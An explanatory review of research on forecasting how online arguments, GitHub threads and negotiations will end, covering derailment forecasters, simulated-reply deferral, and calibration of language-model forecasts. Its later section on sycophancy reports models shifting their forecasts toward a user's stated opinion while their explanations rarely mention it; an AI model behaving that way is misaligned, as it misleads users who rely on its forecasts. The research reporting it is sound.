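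GPT-4o had the best F1 on Wikipedia, at 73.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best on ChangeMyView, at 71.7%. Both scored slightly higher than the specialised models in the comparison, which didn't include Gemma2. But when half of the conversations derail, a model can get a high F1 despite many false alerts. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the attacks on Wikipedia, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 50% of the conversations that didn't derail. On ChangeMyView, Claude caught 89.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 60% of the conversations without one.

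Gemma2 is a much smaller model than GPT-4o or Claude, but it was more accurate on both datasets. Tran and colleagues measured its accuracy at 69.2% on Wikipedia, against 68.3% for GPT-4o, and 71.9% on the original ChangeMyView set, against 64.7% for Claude. One likely reason is that the larger models answered only true or false, so the researchers had no probability threshold they could raise to make them more cautious. These models often mistook passionate but civil debates for hostile ones. They also missed what Olpadkar and colleagues call "slow-burn" derailments, which begin politely and gradually get worse.

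Kenya Nonaka and Mitsuo Yoshida made a similar comparison. The University of Tsukuba reports that language models without special training were as accurate as a model trained on curated data, and sometimes more accurate.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. A search of papers posted since December 2025 found no test of a 2026 frontier model on this task, and in May 2026 Kim and colleagues still treated Gemma2 as the state of the art. Newer models may well do better, but it's hard to guess by how much. The volunteers in Kim and colleagues' small experiment were only about as accurate as Gemma2, so perhaps the first few comments of an argument contain too little information for anyone to do much better.

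### Summaries of GitHub discussions

*Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, December 2025) reports much higher scores for forecasting toxic comments on GitHub, using two prompts. The first has a language model summarise how the participants are treating each other, leaving out the technical content. It takes the model step by step through each person's aims and tactics, changes in tone, and the moments that raised tension. The second prompt contains only this summary and a request for the probability that the discussion will turn toxic.

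With a threshold of 30%, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 86% of 159 toxic threads and raised false alerts in 8 of 207 calm ones. Its F1 was 90%, while CRAFT's never exceeded 58%. On a separate collection of 65 toxic and 243 calm threads, Qwen flagged 85% of the toxic ones and raised about 18 false alerts, for an F1 of 80%. Three-quarters of its alerts were correct, even though only about a fifth of the threads were toxic.

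These results are impressive, but the task was easier than the one in the benchmark. Imran and colleagues removed 34 threads from their dataset because the toxicity had come without warning, so every remaining toxic thread contained some sign of trouble. They also made only one forecast per thread. In toxic threads, they made it just before the first toxic comment, so the model didn't have to decide when to raise an alert. In calm threads, the model had only one chance to raise a false alert. The calm threads were ordinary discussions from the same software projects, and many probably involved no conflict. Imran and colleagues describe cutting the toxic threads short but not the calm ones, so the model may have read some calm threads through to a friendly ending.

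Yilun Hua and colleagues proposed forecasting from summaries in 2024, for conversations in general. With Qwen, the newer prompt scored 90% and theirs scored 75%. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the two were practically tied at 85% when each used its best threshold. On the separate collection, the newer prompt scored about four points higher with either model.

The description of how the tone changed was the most useful part of the summary. Without it, Qwen's F1 fell from 90% to 83%. This fits with Imran and colleagues' finding that the first sign of trouble in a toxic thread was more often a frustrated or impatient comment than an insulting one. The first toxic comment typically came three comments later. It came within a day in 64% of threads but took more than a week in a quarter of them, so a moderator can't assume that a tense thread is safe because it has gone quiet.

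### What transfers to another community

A small forum rarely has thousands of labelled arguments, so it would have to use a forecaster trained elsewhere. In August 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested how well forecasters transfer between Wikipedia, ChangeMyView and GitHub. They also tried to make forecasters easier to transfer by using speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as complaining, thanking or criticising. An act like complaining occurs among both programmers and political debaters, even though the two groups use very different words.

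Yuan and colleagues used an open model from OpenAI to label the training comments with 50 kinds of speech act. They then trained forecasters based on RoBERTa-large to predict both these labels and personal attacks. Once trained, the forecasters need only the text of the conversation.

The researchers compared them using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Random guessing scores 50% on Wikipedia and ChangeMyView and 23% on GitHub, where fewer conversations derail. The figures below are averages over training sets of different sizes, and the last column shows the better of two designs.

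| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Text only | With speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | ChangeMyView | 50% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| ChangeMyView | Wikipedia | 50% | 65.9% | 67.1% |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 23% | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| ChangeMyView | GitHub | 23% | 42.9% | 53.1% |
| GitHub | Wikipedia | 50% | 59.1% | 66.5% |
| GitHub | ChangeMyView | 50% | 56.3% | 57.6% |

Even the text-only forecasters did better than chance on every unfamiliar site. The one trained on ChangeMyView did slightly better on Wikipedia than one trained on Wikipedia, which scored 64.1%. ChangeMyView has several times as much training data, so a large dataset from another forum may help more than a small one from the forum being tested. Adding speech acts helped most when the forecaster was tested on GitHub, where the vocabulary is most different.

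Thresholds transferred much less well. Forecasters trained on GitHub ranked ChangeMyView conversations by risk somewhat better than chance. But when they used the GitHub threshold to make yes-or-no predictions, they did worse than random guessing on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for derailed and calm conversations. A forum that uses a forecaster trained elsewhere will therefore probably need to label some of its own conversations, at least to set the threshold.

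The benefit of speech acts also depends on the alert rule. The table averages a forecaster's predictions over the whole conversation, but under the usual rule, a single high forecast triggers an alert. With the usual rule, the advantage of speech acts for forecasters trained on ChangeMyView and tested on GitHub shrinks from about ten points to less than one. For forecasters both trained and tested on GitHub, the text-only version leads by 11 points under the same rule.

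## Simulating what may be said next, and deciding when to raise an alarm

After each comment, an early-warning system has to either raise an alert or wait. Waiting usually brings better information, because the next comment may be an apology or another jab. But the next comment may also be the personal attack the system is meant to predict, and then the warning comes too late. The system has to choose without knowing whether another comment will come, which is called the problem of the unknown horizon.

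Whether to raise an alert now depends on how soon an attack might come, as well as how likely it is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance of an attack, and we assign a loss of 1 to a false alert and 3 to a missed attack. For simplicity, suppose also that one more comment would make the outcome obvious. Raising the alert now has an expected loss of 0.35, because there is a 35% chance that it is false. Waiting has an expected loss of 3h, where h is the chance that the very next comment is the attack. With the same 65% forecast, the system should wait if h is 5%, because the expected loss from waiting is 0.15, but warn immediately if h is 30%, because that loss rises to 0.90.

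Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, studied the same tradeoff in conversations where an automated assistant books restaurants and taxis. Their forecaster estimates the risk that the assistant will fail at its task. After a quarter of the conversation, it gave a failing conversation a higher risk than a successful one about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 81% after three-quarters of the conversation and hardly changed after that. When the researchers optimised only for early detection, the false positive rate reached 100%. A threshold that kept that rate at or below 15% caught 54% of the failures.

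### Forecasting from imagined continuations

Language models are much better at recognising a personal attack than at anticipating one. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, trained BART, a fairly small model, to classify the Wikipedia conversations in Conversations Gone Awry. It was right 95.5% of the time when it could read the last comment and 65.4% when it couldn't. The researchers therefore had a language model write the missing comment.

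The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral 7B to continue online conversations, because safety training makes most language models less likely to write insults. The fine-tuned model then generated five possible continuations of each conversation. A separate classifier labeled the conversation as derailed or not with each continuation attached, and the majority label became the forecast. The researchers trained this classifier on both real and generated continuations so that it could handle either kind.

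On Wikipedia, this raised accuracy to 71.4%, from 64.5% for a classifier of the same kind that read only the real comments. Using five continuations instead of one added one or two percentage points, and using more than five added very little. On a second dataset, of four-comment exchanges from ChangeMyView, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.1%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. That dataset is also much easier, because every calm exchange in it ends with a reply that changed the original poster's mind.

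Made-up comments contain no new information about the real participants, so they probably help by letting the system make better use of the transcript. A model that learns to write the next comment can learn from every word of a conversation as well as from its label.

The 71.4% isn't comparable with the 69.2% that Gemma2 scored on the same Wikipedia dataset. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan gave their system everything except the last comment and asked whether that comment would be an attack. The system therefore had only one comment to simulate and one chance to raise a false alert, while Gemma2 could raise one after every comment. On a live forum, nobody knows when exactly one comment is left. Tran and colleagues point out that some other evaluations of derailment forecasters have also assumed a known conversation length.

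When Zhang, McKeown and Muresan showed their system only the start of each Wikipedia conversation and let it write as many further comments as it liked, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Comments shown | Mistral alone | Mistral with continuations | BART alone | BART with continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the last | 64.5% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| First four | 61.9% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 64.9% |
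| First two | 56.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

Kim and colleagues tried a similar approach with forecasts throughout the conversation. They simulated possible next comments, had Gemma2 make a forecast for each, and averaged the forecasts. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.2% on ChangeMyView and by 2.5 points on Wikipedia. This wasn't an exact test of the earlier method, because they had trained Gemma2 only on real conversations. Still, the result suggests that simulated comments don't necessarily improve a forecast when the end of the conversation is unknown.

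### When people choose to wait

Kim and colleagues then used simulated comments differently, to decide whether to act on a forecast. They got the idea from watching how people make that decision.

Their nine volunteers, all university students, played a game in which, after each comment in a ChangeMyView conversation, they could either reveal the next one or raise an alert, guessing that the conversation would go awry. The goal was to raise an alert before the attack if the conversation derailed, and to reach the end without one if it stayed calm. Players found out after each conversation whether they had been right, and compared scores after each round.

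After a short warm-up, everyone played two rounds of ten conversations. In the second round, the same conversations went to different players. Each round produced 90 judgments, half of them about calm conversations. In the first round, players raised 11 false alerts and caught 22 of 45 attacks. In the second, they raised 7 false alerts and caught 25 attacks, which gives a false positive rate of 15.6%, a recall of 55.6% and an accuracy of 70%.

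The volunteers made only 45 judgments about calm conversations, so their true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 29%. Even the top of that range is below Gemma2's 36.2% on the same conversations. But the volunteers also missed more attacks than Gemma2 usually does. Gemma2's recall on the full test set is 76.1%, and it would drop to 49.8% if the researchers raised the model's threshold until its false positive rate was 16.6%. The volunteers' recall was about six percentage points higher than that, a difference of roughly three conversations. Much of the gap in false alerts therefore comes from Gemma2 warning more readily than the volunteers.

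Kim and colleagues call this the first human baseline for the task. Zhang and colleagues used a guessing game in 2018 to test people's intuitions about early signs of derailment, but the newer game also tested when people would act on them.

By one measure, the volunteers raised alerts at lower levels of tension than Gemma2 did, so waiting until a conversation was more heated probably doesn't explain their low false positive rate. Kim and colleagues measured tension by Gemma2's estimated probability of derailment, which averaged 61% when volunteers raised an alert and 72% when Gemma2 did.

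The researchers suspected that people wait when they expect tension to subside, so they checked how often Gemma2's estimate fell immediately after an alert. It fell after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts, compared with 61% of the model's own. The comparison is somewhat biased against the model, because only its own alerts are triggered by unusually high estimates, which tend to fall anyway.

A fairer comparison includes only moments when Gemma2 raised a false alert. The estimate then fell in 78.6% of the cases where the volunteers chose to wait, compared with 71.6% of all Gemma2's false alerts. This fits the idea that people can sense a recovery coming, but a seven-point difference in such a small sample is weak evidence.

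### The deferral rule

To imitate this patience, Kim and colleagues added a second decision to the usual threshold rule. Their system works as follows:

1. Gemma2 reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of derailment. If this is no higher than the threshold, the system waits for the next comment.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, another model writes ten possible next replies. This model is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ChangeMyView conversations.
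3. Gemma2 makes a new estimate for each simulated reply, as if someone had posted it. A reply counts as calm if it brings the estimate down to the threshold or below.
4. If more than seven of the ten replies are calm, the system waits. Otherwise, it raises the alert.
5. If the system waited and the conversation continues, it repeats the whole process after the next real comment.

With T as the threshold and C as the number of calm replies, the system raises an alert when

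P(derailment | u₁, …, uₖ) > T and C ≤ 7

Suppose the threshold is 60% and a sarcastic question pushes the estimate to 65%. The usual rule would raise an alert at once. Under the new rule, the system simulates ten replies and waits if more than seven of them bring the estimate to 60% or lower. Here eight do, so it waits. If one of those eight had lowered the estimate only to 62%, the system would raise the alert.

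The simulated replies are a random sample, so chance can affect the decision in close cases. If each reply independently had a 75% chance of being calm, the system would get at least eight calm replies, and therefore wait, about 53% of the time. A second run at the same point in the conversation could easily raise an alert instead. If each reply had a 90% chance of being calm, the system would wait 93% of the time.

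In one real argument about criticism of Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships with much younger women, one person asked whether another was saying that people shouldn't be allowed to call him creepy. Gemma2's estimate rose to 65%, high enough for an alert, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited for the real reply. The estimate then fell to 50%, and the conversation stayed civil. Kim and colleagues found that many of the false alerts their rule avoided were similar, in that a comment that sounded hostile turned out to be a misunderstanding or the conversation recovered.

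### What deferral gains

On the enlarged ChangeMyView dataset, averaged over five training runs, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9% | 34.3% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Selective deferral | 70.9% | 26.7% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| Random deferral | 69.4% | 30.2% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Stricter threshold ("oracle") | 70.0% | 26.7% | 71.5% | 66.8% |

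For every 100 conversations, half of which derail, deferral avoids about four false alerts but misses about four more attacks, so accuracy stays the same.

The trade-off would be more favourable on a real forum, where most conversations are calm. If 50 of 1,000 conversations derailed and these rates stayed the same, deferral would avoid about 72 false alerts and miss about four more attacks than Gemma2 alone. Still, only 12% of its alerts would be right, up from 10%. Whether avoiding 72 false alerts justifies missing four more attacks depends on what happens after an alert.

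Random deferral tests whether the simulated replies help the system choose when to wait. It waits about as often as the deferral rule, but at random moments. It lost almost as much recall as the rule but avoided only about half as many false alerts, so the simulations do help.

The oracle threshold tests whether making Gemma2 stricter, without simulation, gives the same result. The researchers set this threshold using the test answers, which no real system would have, so that its false positive rate matched that of deferral. With it, Gemma2 caught 66.8% of attacks, compared with 68.4% for deferral, and was 0.9 points less accurate. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of calm replies the rule requires, deferral was always slightly more accurate than a comparable threshold, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Raising the threshold would therefore have achieved most of the reduction in false alerts.

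Deferral didn't help on Wikipedia, where it lowered the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3% and reduced recall from 75.4% to 71.6%. An oracle threshold did better than deferral on both measures, with a false positive rate of 33.5% and a recall of 72.6%. Kim and colleagues expected a smaller benefit there because the Wikipedia dataset contains few recoveries.

### Looking only one reply ahead

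The rule can go wrong even when its simulations are accurate. In another ChangeMyView conversation, about whether humans can understand God, one person dismissed a comment with a swear word and another scolded them for not contributing. The estimate rose to 65%, but nine of ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The next real comment lowered the estimate to 47%, but it ended with a sarcastic question, "There, that better?", which the simulations had not predicted. The scolder answered dismissively, and the estimate rose only to 53%. The next comment was the attack, and the system had never raised an alert.

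Simulating further ahead might help with such cases, but the computation required grows quickly. Ten possible replies, each with ten possible answers, make 100 simulated conversations, and a third step makes 1,000. The current rule can only delay an alert, but Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could raise one early when most of the simulated replies escalate, even if the estimate is below the threshold.

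### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

The rule also depends on simulated replies resembling what people would write. If the replies are too friendly, the system will wait too often and miss attacks, and if they are too hostile, it will hardly ever wait.

Several studies suggest that language models tend to simulate people who are too agreeable. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue 300 real meetings and debates. With ordinary instructions, the simulated speakers interrupted, dodged questions and misunderstood one another far less than the real ones. When asked for such behaviour at realistic rates, the models produced too much of it. Fine-tuning on human conversations led to too much repetition.

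In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more uniformly polite than real ones and less likely to make accusations.

But some simulations err in the other direction. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) tested models that imitated particular social media users, given those users' old posts as examples. Nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than the users' typical posts.

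A constant bias would be fairly easy to correct. If simulated people were always a little too nice, the system could require nine calm replies instead of eight. Simulations that miss which people are about to lose patience would be much harder to correct. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found this error in sales conversations. The simulated customers stayed willing to buy in the very cases where the real customers became less willing.

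A simulated reply can sound human and still be calmer than the one the real person would have written. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested nine open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier could tell the simulated replies from real ones 70–80% of the time even after the researchers tried to make them more realistic, and toxicity was one of the most useful clues. People are easier to fool, and Pagan and colleagues cite research in which simulated discussions passed as human. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to pick out the human conversation and used real Reddit discussions for comparison.

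For deferral, the most relevant test is whether simulated replies move the forecast in the same direction as real ones. In Kim and colleagues' test data, Gemma2's estimate fell after 83.5% of the moments when the system waited, compared with 55.3% of all moments when Gemma2 alone would have raised an alert. The simulations therefore predicted the next change in the estimate fairly well, at least on the forum whose conversations the simulator was trained on.

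The simulated replies could still be too polite. In one Wikipedia discussion, an editor deleted a colleague's section on Kepler's third law and hoped the colleague wouldn't find this confrontational. All ten simulated replies were calm, and many thanked the editor or said they had taken no offence. The real colleague conceded one point and disagreed with the rest. Waiting rather than raising an alarm was still the right decision.

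## Predicting how negotiations end

Negotiators usually state what they want in numbers, which makes the result easier to forecast. Once a buyer has offered $150 and a seller has asked for $225, anyone can guess that they will settle in between. It is harder to forecast the result from the way they talk before they make any offers.

### The first five minutes

In *Thin Slices of Negotiation*, Curhan and Pentland (2007) tried to predict the outcome of negotiations from the sound of people's voices. They paired 112 business students at random. One student in each pair played a middle manager seeking a transfer, and the other played a vice president who had to approve it. The two negotiated over eight issues, such as salary, holiday and moving costs, and scored points according to private tables.

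A computer analysed the first five minutes of each recording, ignoring the meaning of the words. It measured:

- **Activity:** the share of the time a person spoke.
- **Engagement:** how much a person influenced when the other one spoke.
- **Emphasis:** how much a person's pitch and volume varied.
- **Mirroring:** how often the two traded very short remarks, such as "OK?" and "OK!".

In the 50 pairs the researchers could analyse, a model based on these measures explained 30% of the variance in individual points, meaning its squared errors were 30% smaller than those from guessing the average. Vice presidents who talked more did better, and so did managers in conversations with more mirroring. In both roles, people whose voices varied more did worse, and their partners did better.

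The 30% figure is probably too high for a forecast, because Curhan and Pentland fitted the model to the same 50 negotiations and didn't test it on new ones. Some of the results also depended on the details of the analysis. In an earlier manuscript on the experiment, Curhan, Pentland and colleagues used 46 pairs and a different regression, and mirroring explained 9% of the variance in the two sides' combined points. In the published version, the measures explained none of it.

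Curhan and Pentland suggest that software could give negotiators live feedback on their voices, but say someone should first check whether changing one's voice improves the result. A steady voice may only be a sign of a skilled negotiator, in which case imitating it would achieve little.

### Prices and words

*Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) used typed negotiations from CraigslistBargain. Its models read the first part of a negotiation and predicted the agreed price. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of that price. The researchers left out failed negotiations, so the models never had to predict whether the buyer and seller would reach a deal.

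They compared BERT with a random forest, a simpler method that averages many decision trees. One version of the random forest used only the type of item, the buyer's private target and the latest prices mentioned. A second version also used about 300 measures of the wording.

| Share of messages seen | Random forest, prices only | Random forest, prices and wording | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
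| 40% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 67.9% |
| 60% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 100% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 92.4% |

Always predicting the same fraction of the listed price, without reading the negotiation, was correct 56.7% of the time. Including the wording of the messages improved the random forest's accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose most between 60% and 80% of the way through the messages, probably because many people had named the final price by then.

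In one negotiation over a bicycle listed at $300, BERT predicted a final price of about $226 after a fifth of the messages and $227 after two-fifths. Then the buyer offered $150, the seller asked for $225, and the prediction fell to $197. They settled on $200.

*Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could predict the outcome of a negotiation from words alone. Pairs of participants negotiated by voice over a house listed at $240,000, with bonus pay that depended on the result. The models were given transcripts with every number replaced by a placeholder and predicted whether the final price would be above or below $230,000.

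The best model, which used categories of words such as money and negative emotion, was right 63.1% of the time. It beat Longformer, a neural network built for long texts. Including more of the conversation didn't clearly help, but a model given the offers improved steadily.

Only 119 negotiations were suitable for this test, so the 63.1% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It is also the best of several results, so chance probably inflated it somewhat. A model trained on Craigslist negotiations reached at most 54% on the house negotiations, compared with 60% for a similar model trained on those negotiations.

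The task may have been hard partly because the agreed prices varied so little, with a standard deviation of only $3,100. When participants could exchange only numerical offers, the average price was nearly the same, but the standard deviation was $10,400. Talking apparently led people to agree on more similar prices, which left less variation for a model to predict.

### Forecasting with probabilities

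Sometimes a negotiator needs to know the chance of a deal more than its likely price. FortUne Dial, which Sicilia and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language models can estimate such chances. It covers eight outcomes:

- a personal attack on Wikipedia
- a personal attack on Reddit
- the deletion of a Wikipedia article
- a win for the side that brought a case to the US Supreme Court
- a donation to charity
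- a deal over a set of objects
- a good price for the buyer on Craigslist
- two campers who are both happy with how they divided their supplies

The researchers cut off each conversation at a random point and asked a model for one forecast. They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, several sizes of Llama-2, and Zephyr, a small open model.

An implicit forecast is the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next word, while a direct forecast is a percentage that the model writes out. The implicit forecast works much as in the derailment benchmark, except that the probability is spread over every word the model could write next, not just "yes" and "no".

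Without any correction, Llama-2 70B's direct forecasts were much better than its implicit ones. The direct forecasts had a Brier score of 0.250, the same as always forecasting 50%. The implicit forecasts scored 0.661 and, across set-ups, were 49 percentage points too low on average. This may be because a chatbot often begins its answer with a word that doesn't express agreement, even when it is about to agree.

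### How much GPT-4 could predict

The researchers tried two ways of improving the forecasts. One was to tell the model how often the outcome happens in that kind of conversation. The other was to rescale its forecasts using about 250 conversations with known outcomes.

Rescaling works on the odds. It first converts a forecast p into log-odds, adjusts them with two numbers, τ and β, and converts the result back into a probability:

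new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / τ − β

If τ is 2 and β is 0, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). This helps if the model is overconfident. If the forecasts are also too low on average, a negative β raises them all. A β of −0.7 roughly doubles the odds, so the 75% becomes 86%.

These were the Brier scores for direct forecasts, averaged over the datasets:

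| Help given to the model | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 0.250 |
| A wrong average | 0.227 | 0.236 |
| The right average | 0.218 | 0.220 |
| Rescaling | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| The right average and rescaling | 0.207 | 0.221 |

With both kinds of help, GPT-4 had a skill score of 8.5%, which is roughly the share of the variance in outcomes that it explained. Llama-2 70B scored 2.3%.

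The skill scores imply that always forecasting the average, without reading the conversation, would give a Brier score of about 0.226. Without any help, GPT-4 did slightly worse than that. Rescaling alone made its forecasts better than this baseline, even though rescaling can't change which of two conversations gets the higher forecast. GPT-4's original forecasts must therefore have already reflected something useful in the transcripts, but with poorly calibrated probabilities.

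An improvement of 8.5% is modest but not negligible. Suppose an outcome happens in half of all conversations. A calibrated forecaster that gave the outcome a 65% chance in half of them and a 35% chance in the rest would have a skill score of 9%. Such forecasts could help someone decide which of many negotiations need attention, but they wouldn't be much help in predicting any single one.

Sicilia and colleagues didn't test people on the same conversations, so it isn't clear how much better a forecaster could do.

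### Training smaller models to forecast

The researchers also trained smaller models on conversations with known outcomes. For implicit forecasts, they used ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of "yes" when the outcome happened and of "no" when it didn't.

This doesn't work directly for written percentages, because the model produces a piece of text and a program then has to read the number out of it. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for each forecast:

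reward = ln(p) if the outcome happened, ln(1 − p) if it didn't

The logarithmic scoring rule gives an 80% forecast a score of −0.22 if the outcome happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper.

The forecasts that earned these rewards could come from sources other than the model being trained. The most successful method grouped similar conversations and used the average outcome of each group as an example forecast. Copying the forecasts of a model that had already done well on the training data was less effective on new kinds of conversation.

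The table compares Llama-2 7B with the untrained Llama-2 70B, which is ten times its size. Positive numbers mean the 7B model had a lower Brier score.

| Test conversations | 7B before training | 7B trained on implicit forecasts | 7B trained on direct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training datasets | not reported | +11.4% | −3.2% |
| From new datasets, with data for corrections | −3.2% | +3.7% | −3.4% |
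| From new datasets, without such data | −5.1% | +0.7% | −2.3% |

Training on implicit forecasts was clearly better than training on direct forecasts when the test conversations resembled the training data. On new datasets, the advantage was smaller and less reliable. In the hardest of three tests without data for corrections, the model trained on implicit forecasts did 6.9% worse than the 70B model, while the model trained on direct forecasts did 4.5% better.

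Directly trained models probably gained less elsewhere because their forecasts varied too little. The standard deviation of their forecasts was about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for implicitly trained models. Staying close to the average helps a model avoid big mistakes but limits how much skill it can show.

The 70B model was also fairly easy to beat, since its forecasts were only slightly better than the average. The results mainly show that training on a few thousand examples of the right kind can improve forecasts more than using a much larger model. This matches the research on personal attacks, where the fine-tuned Gemma2 9B was more accurate than GPT-4o.

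### Too few unhappy endings

GPT-4 underestimated the chance of unhappy outcomes by about 11 percentage points, and Llama-2 70B by about 6. These outcomes included personal attacks, dissatisfied negotiators and refusals to donate. Across all outcomes, both models' estimates were only about 1 point too low, so the error was specific to conversations that ended badly.

Sicilia and colleagues suggest that this comes from preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they like. Raters presumably dislike conflict, so a model might learn to avoid writing about it or predicting it.

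The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Llama-2 7B had also gone through preference training, yet its bias was only 0.4 points. Zephyr 7B's forecasts were 10.6 points too low, but it learned from the outputs of larger models and may have picked up the bias from them. The researchers didn't compare the same model before and after preference training, which would be a much better test.

The datasets may also explain part of the gap. Half of the conversations in the Wikipedia and Reddit data lead to attacks, so a model that assumed the usual, lower rate would underestimate them here, even if it had no bias against predicting conflict. Only some of the prompts gave the models the true average.

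Whatever its cause, such a bias could do harm, because a mediator who relied on GPT-4's raw forecasts would be too optimistic about the conversations that needed help. If the bias is about the same everywhere, rescaling the forecasts can remove it. The researchers' training also reduced it in some models. After training on implicit forecasts, for example, Zephyr's bias on unhappy outcomes shrank to 1.5 points, but its forecasts for all outcomes together became 9 points too low.

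### How sure the speakers are

A negotiator often wants to know how the other person feels about an offer, but the other person may not be sure. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) asked language models to predict how strongly speakers would express such feelings.

The researchers used three sets of conversations. In the camping negotiations, participants rated their satisfaction with the deal. In video calls between strangers, participants rated how much they liked each other. In conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, crowdworkers judged how satisfied the customer was. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities so that they could score a model on how close its predictions came to them.

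The raw predictions were off by an average of 45 percentage points. Rescaling them with 100 examples cut the error to 22 points, but they still explained only 1.5% of the variance on average and about 7% at best. GPT-4o's rescaled predictions explained 6.8% of the variance in the booking conversations, 3.7% in the camping negotiations and 0.6% in the video calls.

The speakers in the video calls also did poorly at guessing how much their partners liked them. After the same kind of rescaling, their guesses explained only 2.7% of the variance. Strangers getting to know each other tend to be polite, so what they say reveals little about what they think. Negotiators have an even stronger reason to hide their feelings, because an enthusiastic buyer is likely to pay more.

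Sicilia and Alikhani also tested whether models could tell when speakers were wrong about each other. For example, if someone thought there was an 80% chance that their partner liked them when the real chance was 50%, the model had to predict the 30-point gap. None of the models' written forecasts did better than guessing the average gap, even after rescaling.

### When the person asking has an opinion

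A negotiator who asks a model for a forecast often has their own view of the outcome. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tested whether that view influences the model's forecast. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong.

In one study, models predicted the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations from FortUne Dial. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer and said they were curious to hear the model's thoughts. When the suggestion was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points. When it was right, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 points. On factual and reasoning questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by only 7 to 20 points. Models may defer to users more on forecasts because no one can yet show that the user is wrong.

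Adding "I am about 20% sure I am correct" to a user's suggestion slightly reduced its effect on the larger models. For Qwen2 72B, a wrong suggestion then lowered accuracy by 17 points instead of 21. Only 1.5% of the model explanations the researchers checked mentioned the user's suggestion, so the explanations gave users little warning of its influence.

To estimate how likely the model's answer was to be right, the researchers then extended rescaling to account for whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user had sounded. With one way of measuring the model's confidence, this raised the skill score from −0.6% to 5.0%, but only when the users' own confidence was reliable, so that those who said they were 80% sure were right about 80% of the time. With less reliable users, the score was 0.2%.

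Sycophancy makes it harder to keep a forecast from influencing the negotiation. If a seller asks a chatbot how likely a deal is and reveals that they expect one, the chatbot may give a higher probability to match, and the seller may then hold out for a better price.

### What newer models have shown

An opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its forecast after hearing one isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the effect more carefully than earlier work, by comparing models' responses when the user held an opinion with their responses when the prompt attributed the same opinion to someone else. It combined conversations from FortUne Dial with questions about morality and cultural norms.

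On average, the user's opinion shifted the estimate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, by the equivalent of going from 50% to 54%. The equivalent shift was from 50% to 60% for GPT-4o mini and to 76% for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. Slightly less than half of Claude's shift, and about a fifth of GPT-4o mini's, came from the opinion being the user's own. The rest came from the prompt including an opinion at all.

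Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a deal a 50% chance. It also says that the buyer would ask about delivery in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 30% of those that don't. If the buyer then asks about delivery, Bayes' rule gives

P(deal | question) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 67%

A model that answered 90% would be 23 points away from what its own numbers imply. In the study, the typical gap was 27 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 points for GPT-4o mini, even when the prompt didn't mention anyone's opinion. This tests only consistency, so a model could pass and still make bad forecasts. But gaps this large suggest some caution about relying on a single stated percentage.

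Calibration can also be poor even when a model's best guess is fairly good. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) tested probabilities for what a negotiator should believe partway through, which is a different task from forecasting the final result. Treating every possibility as equally likely gave a Brier score of 0.139, where lower is better. A model trained on the correct answers picked the right possibility 45% of the time but scored 0.163. A method that combined many samples from a model scored 0.085 without using the correct answers.

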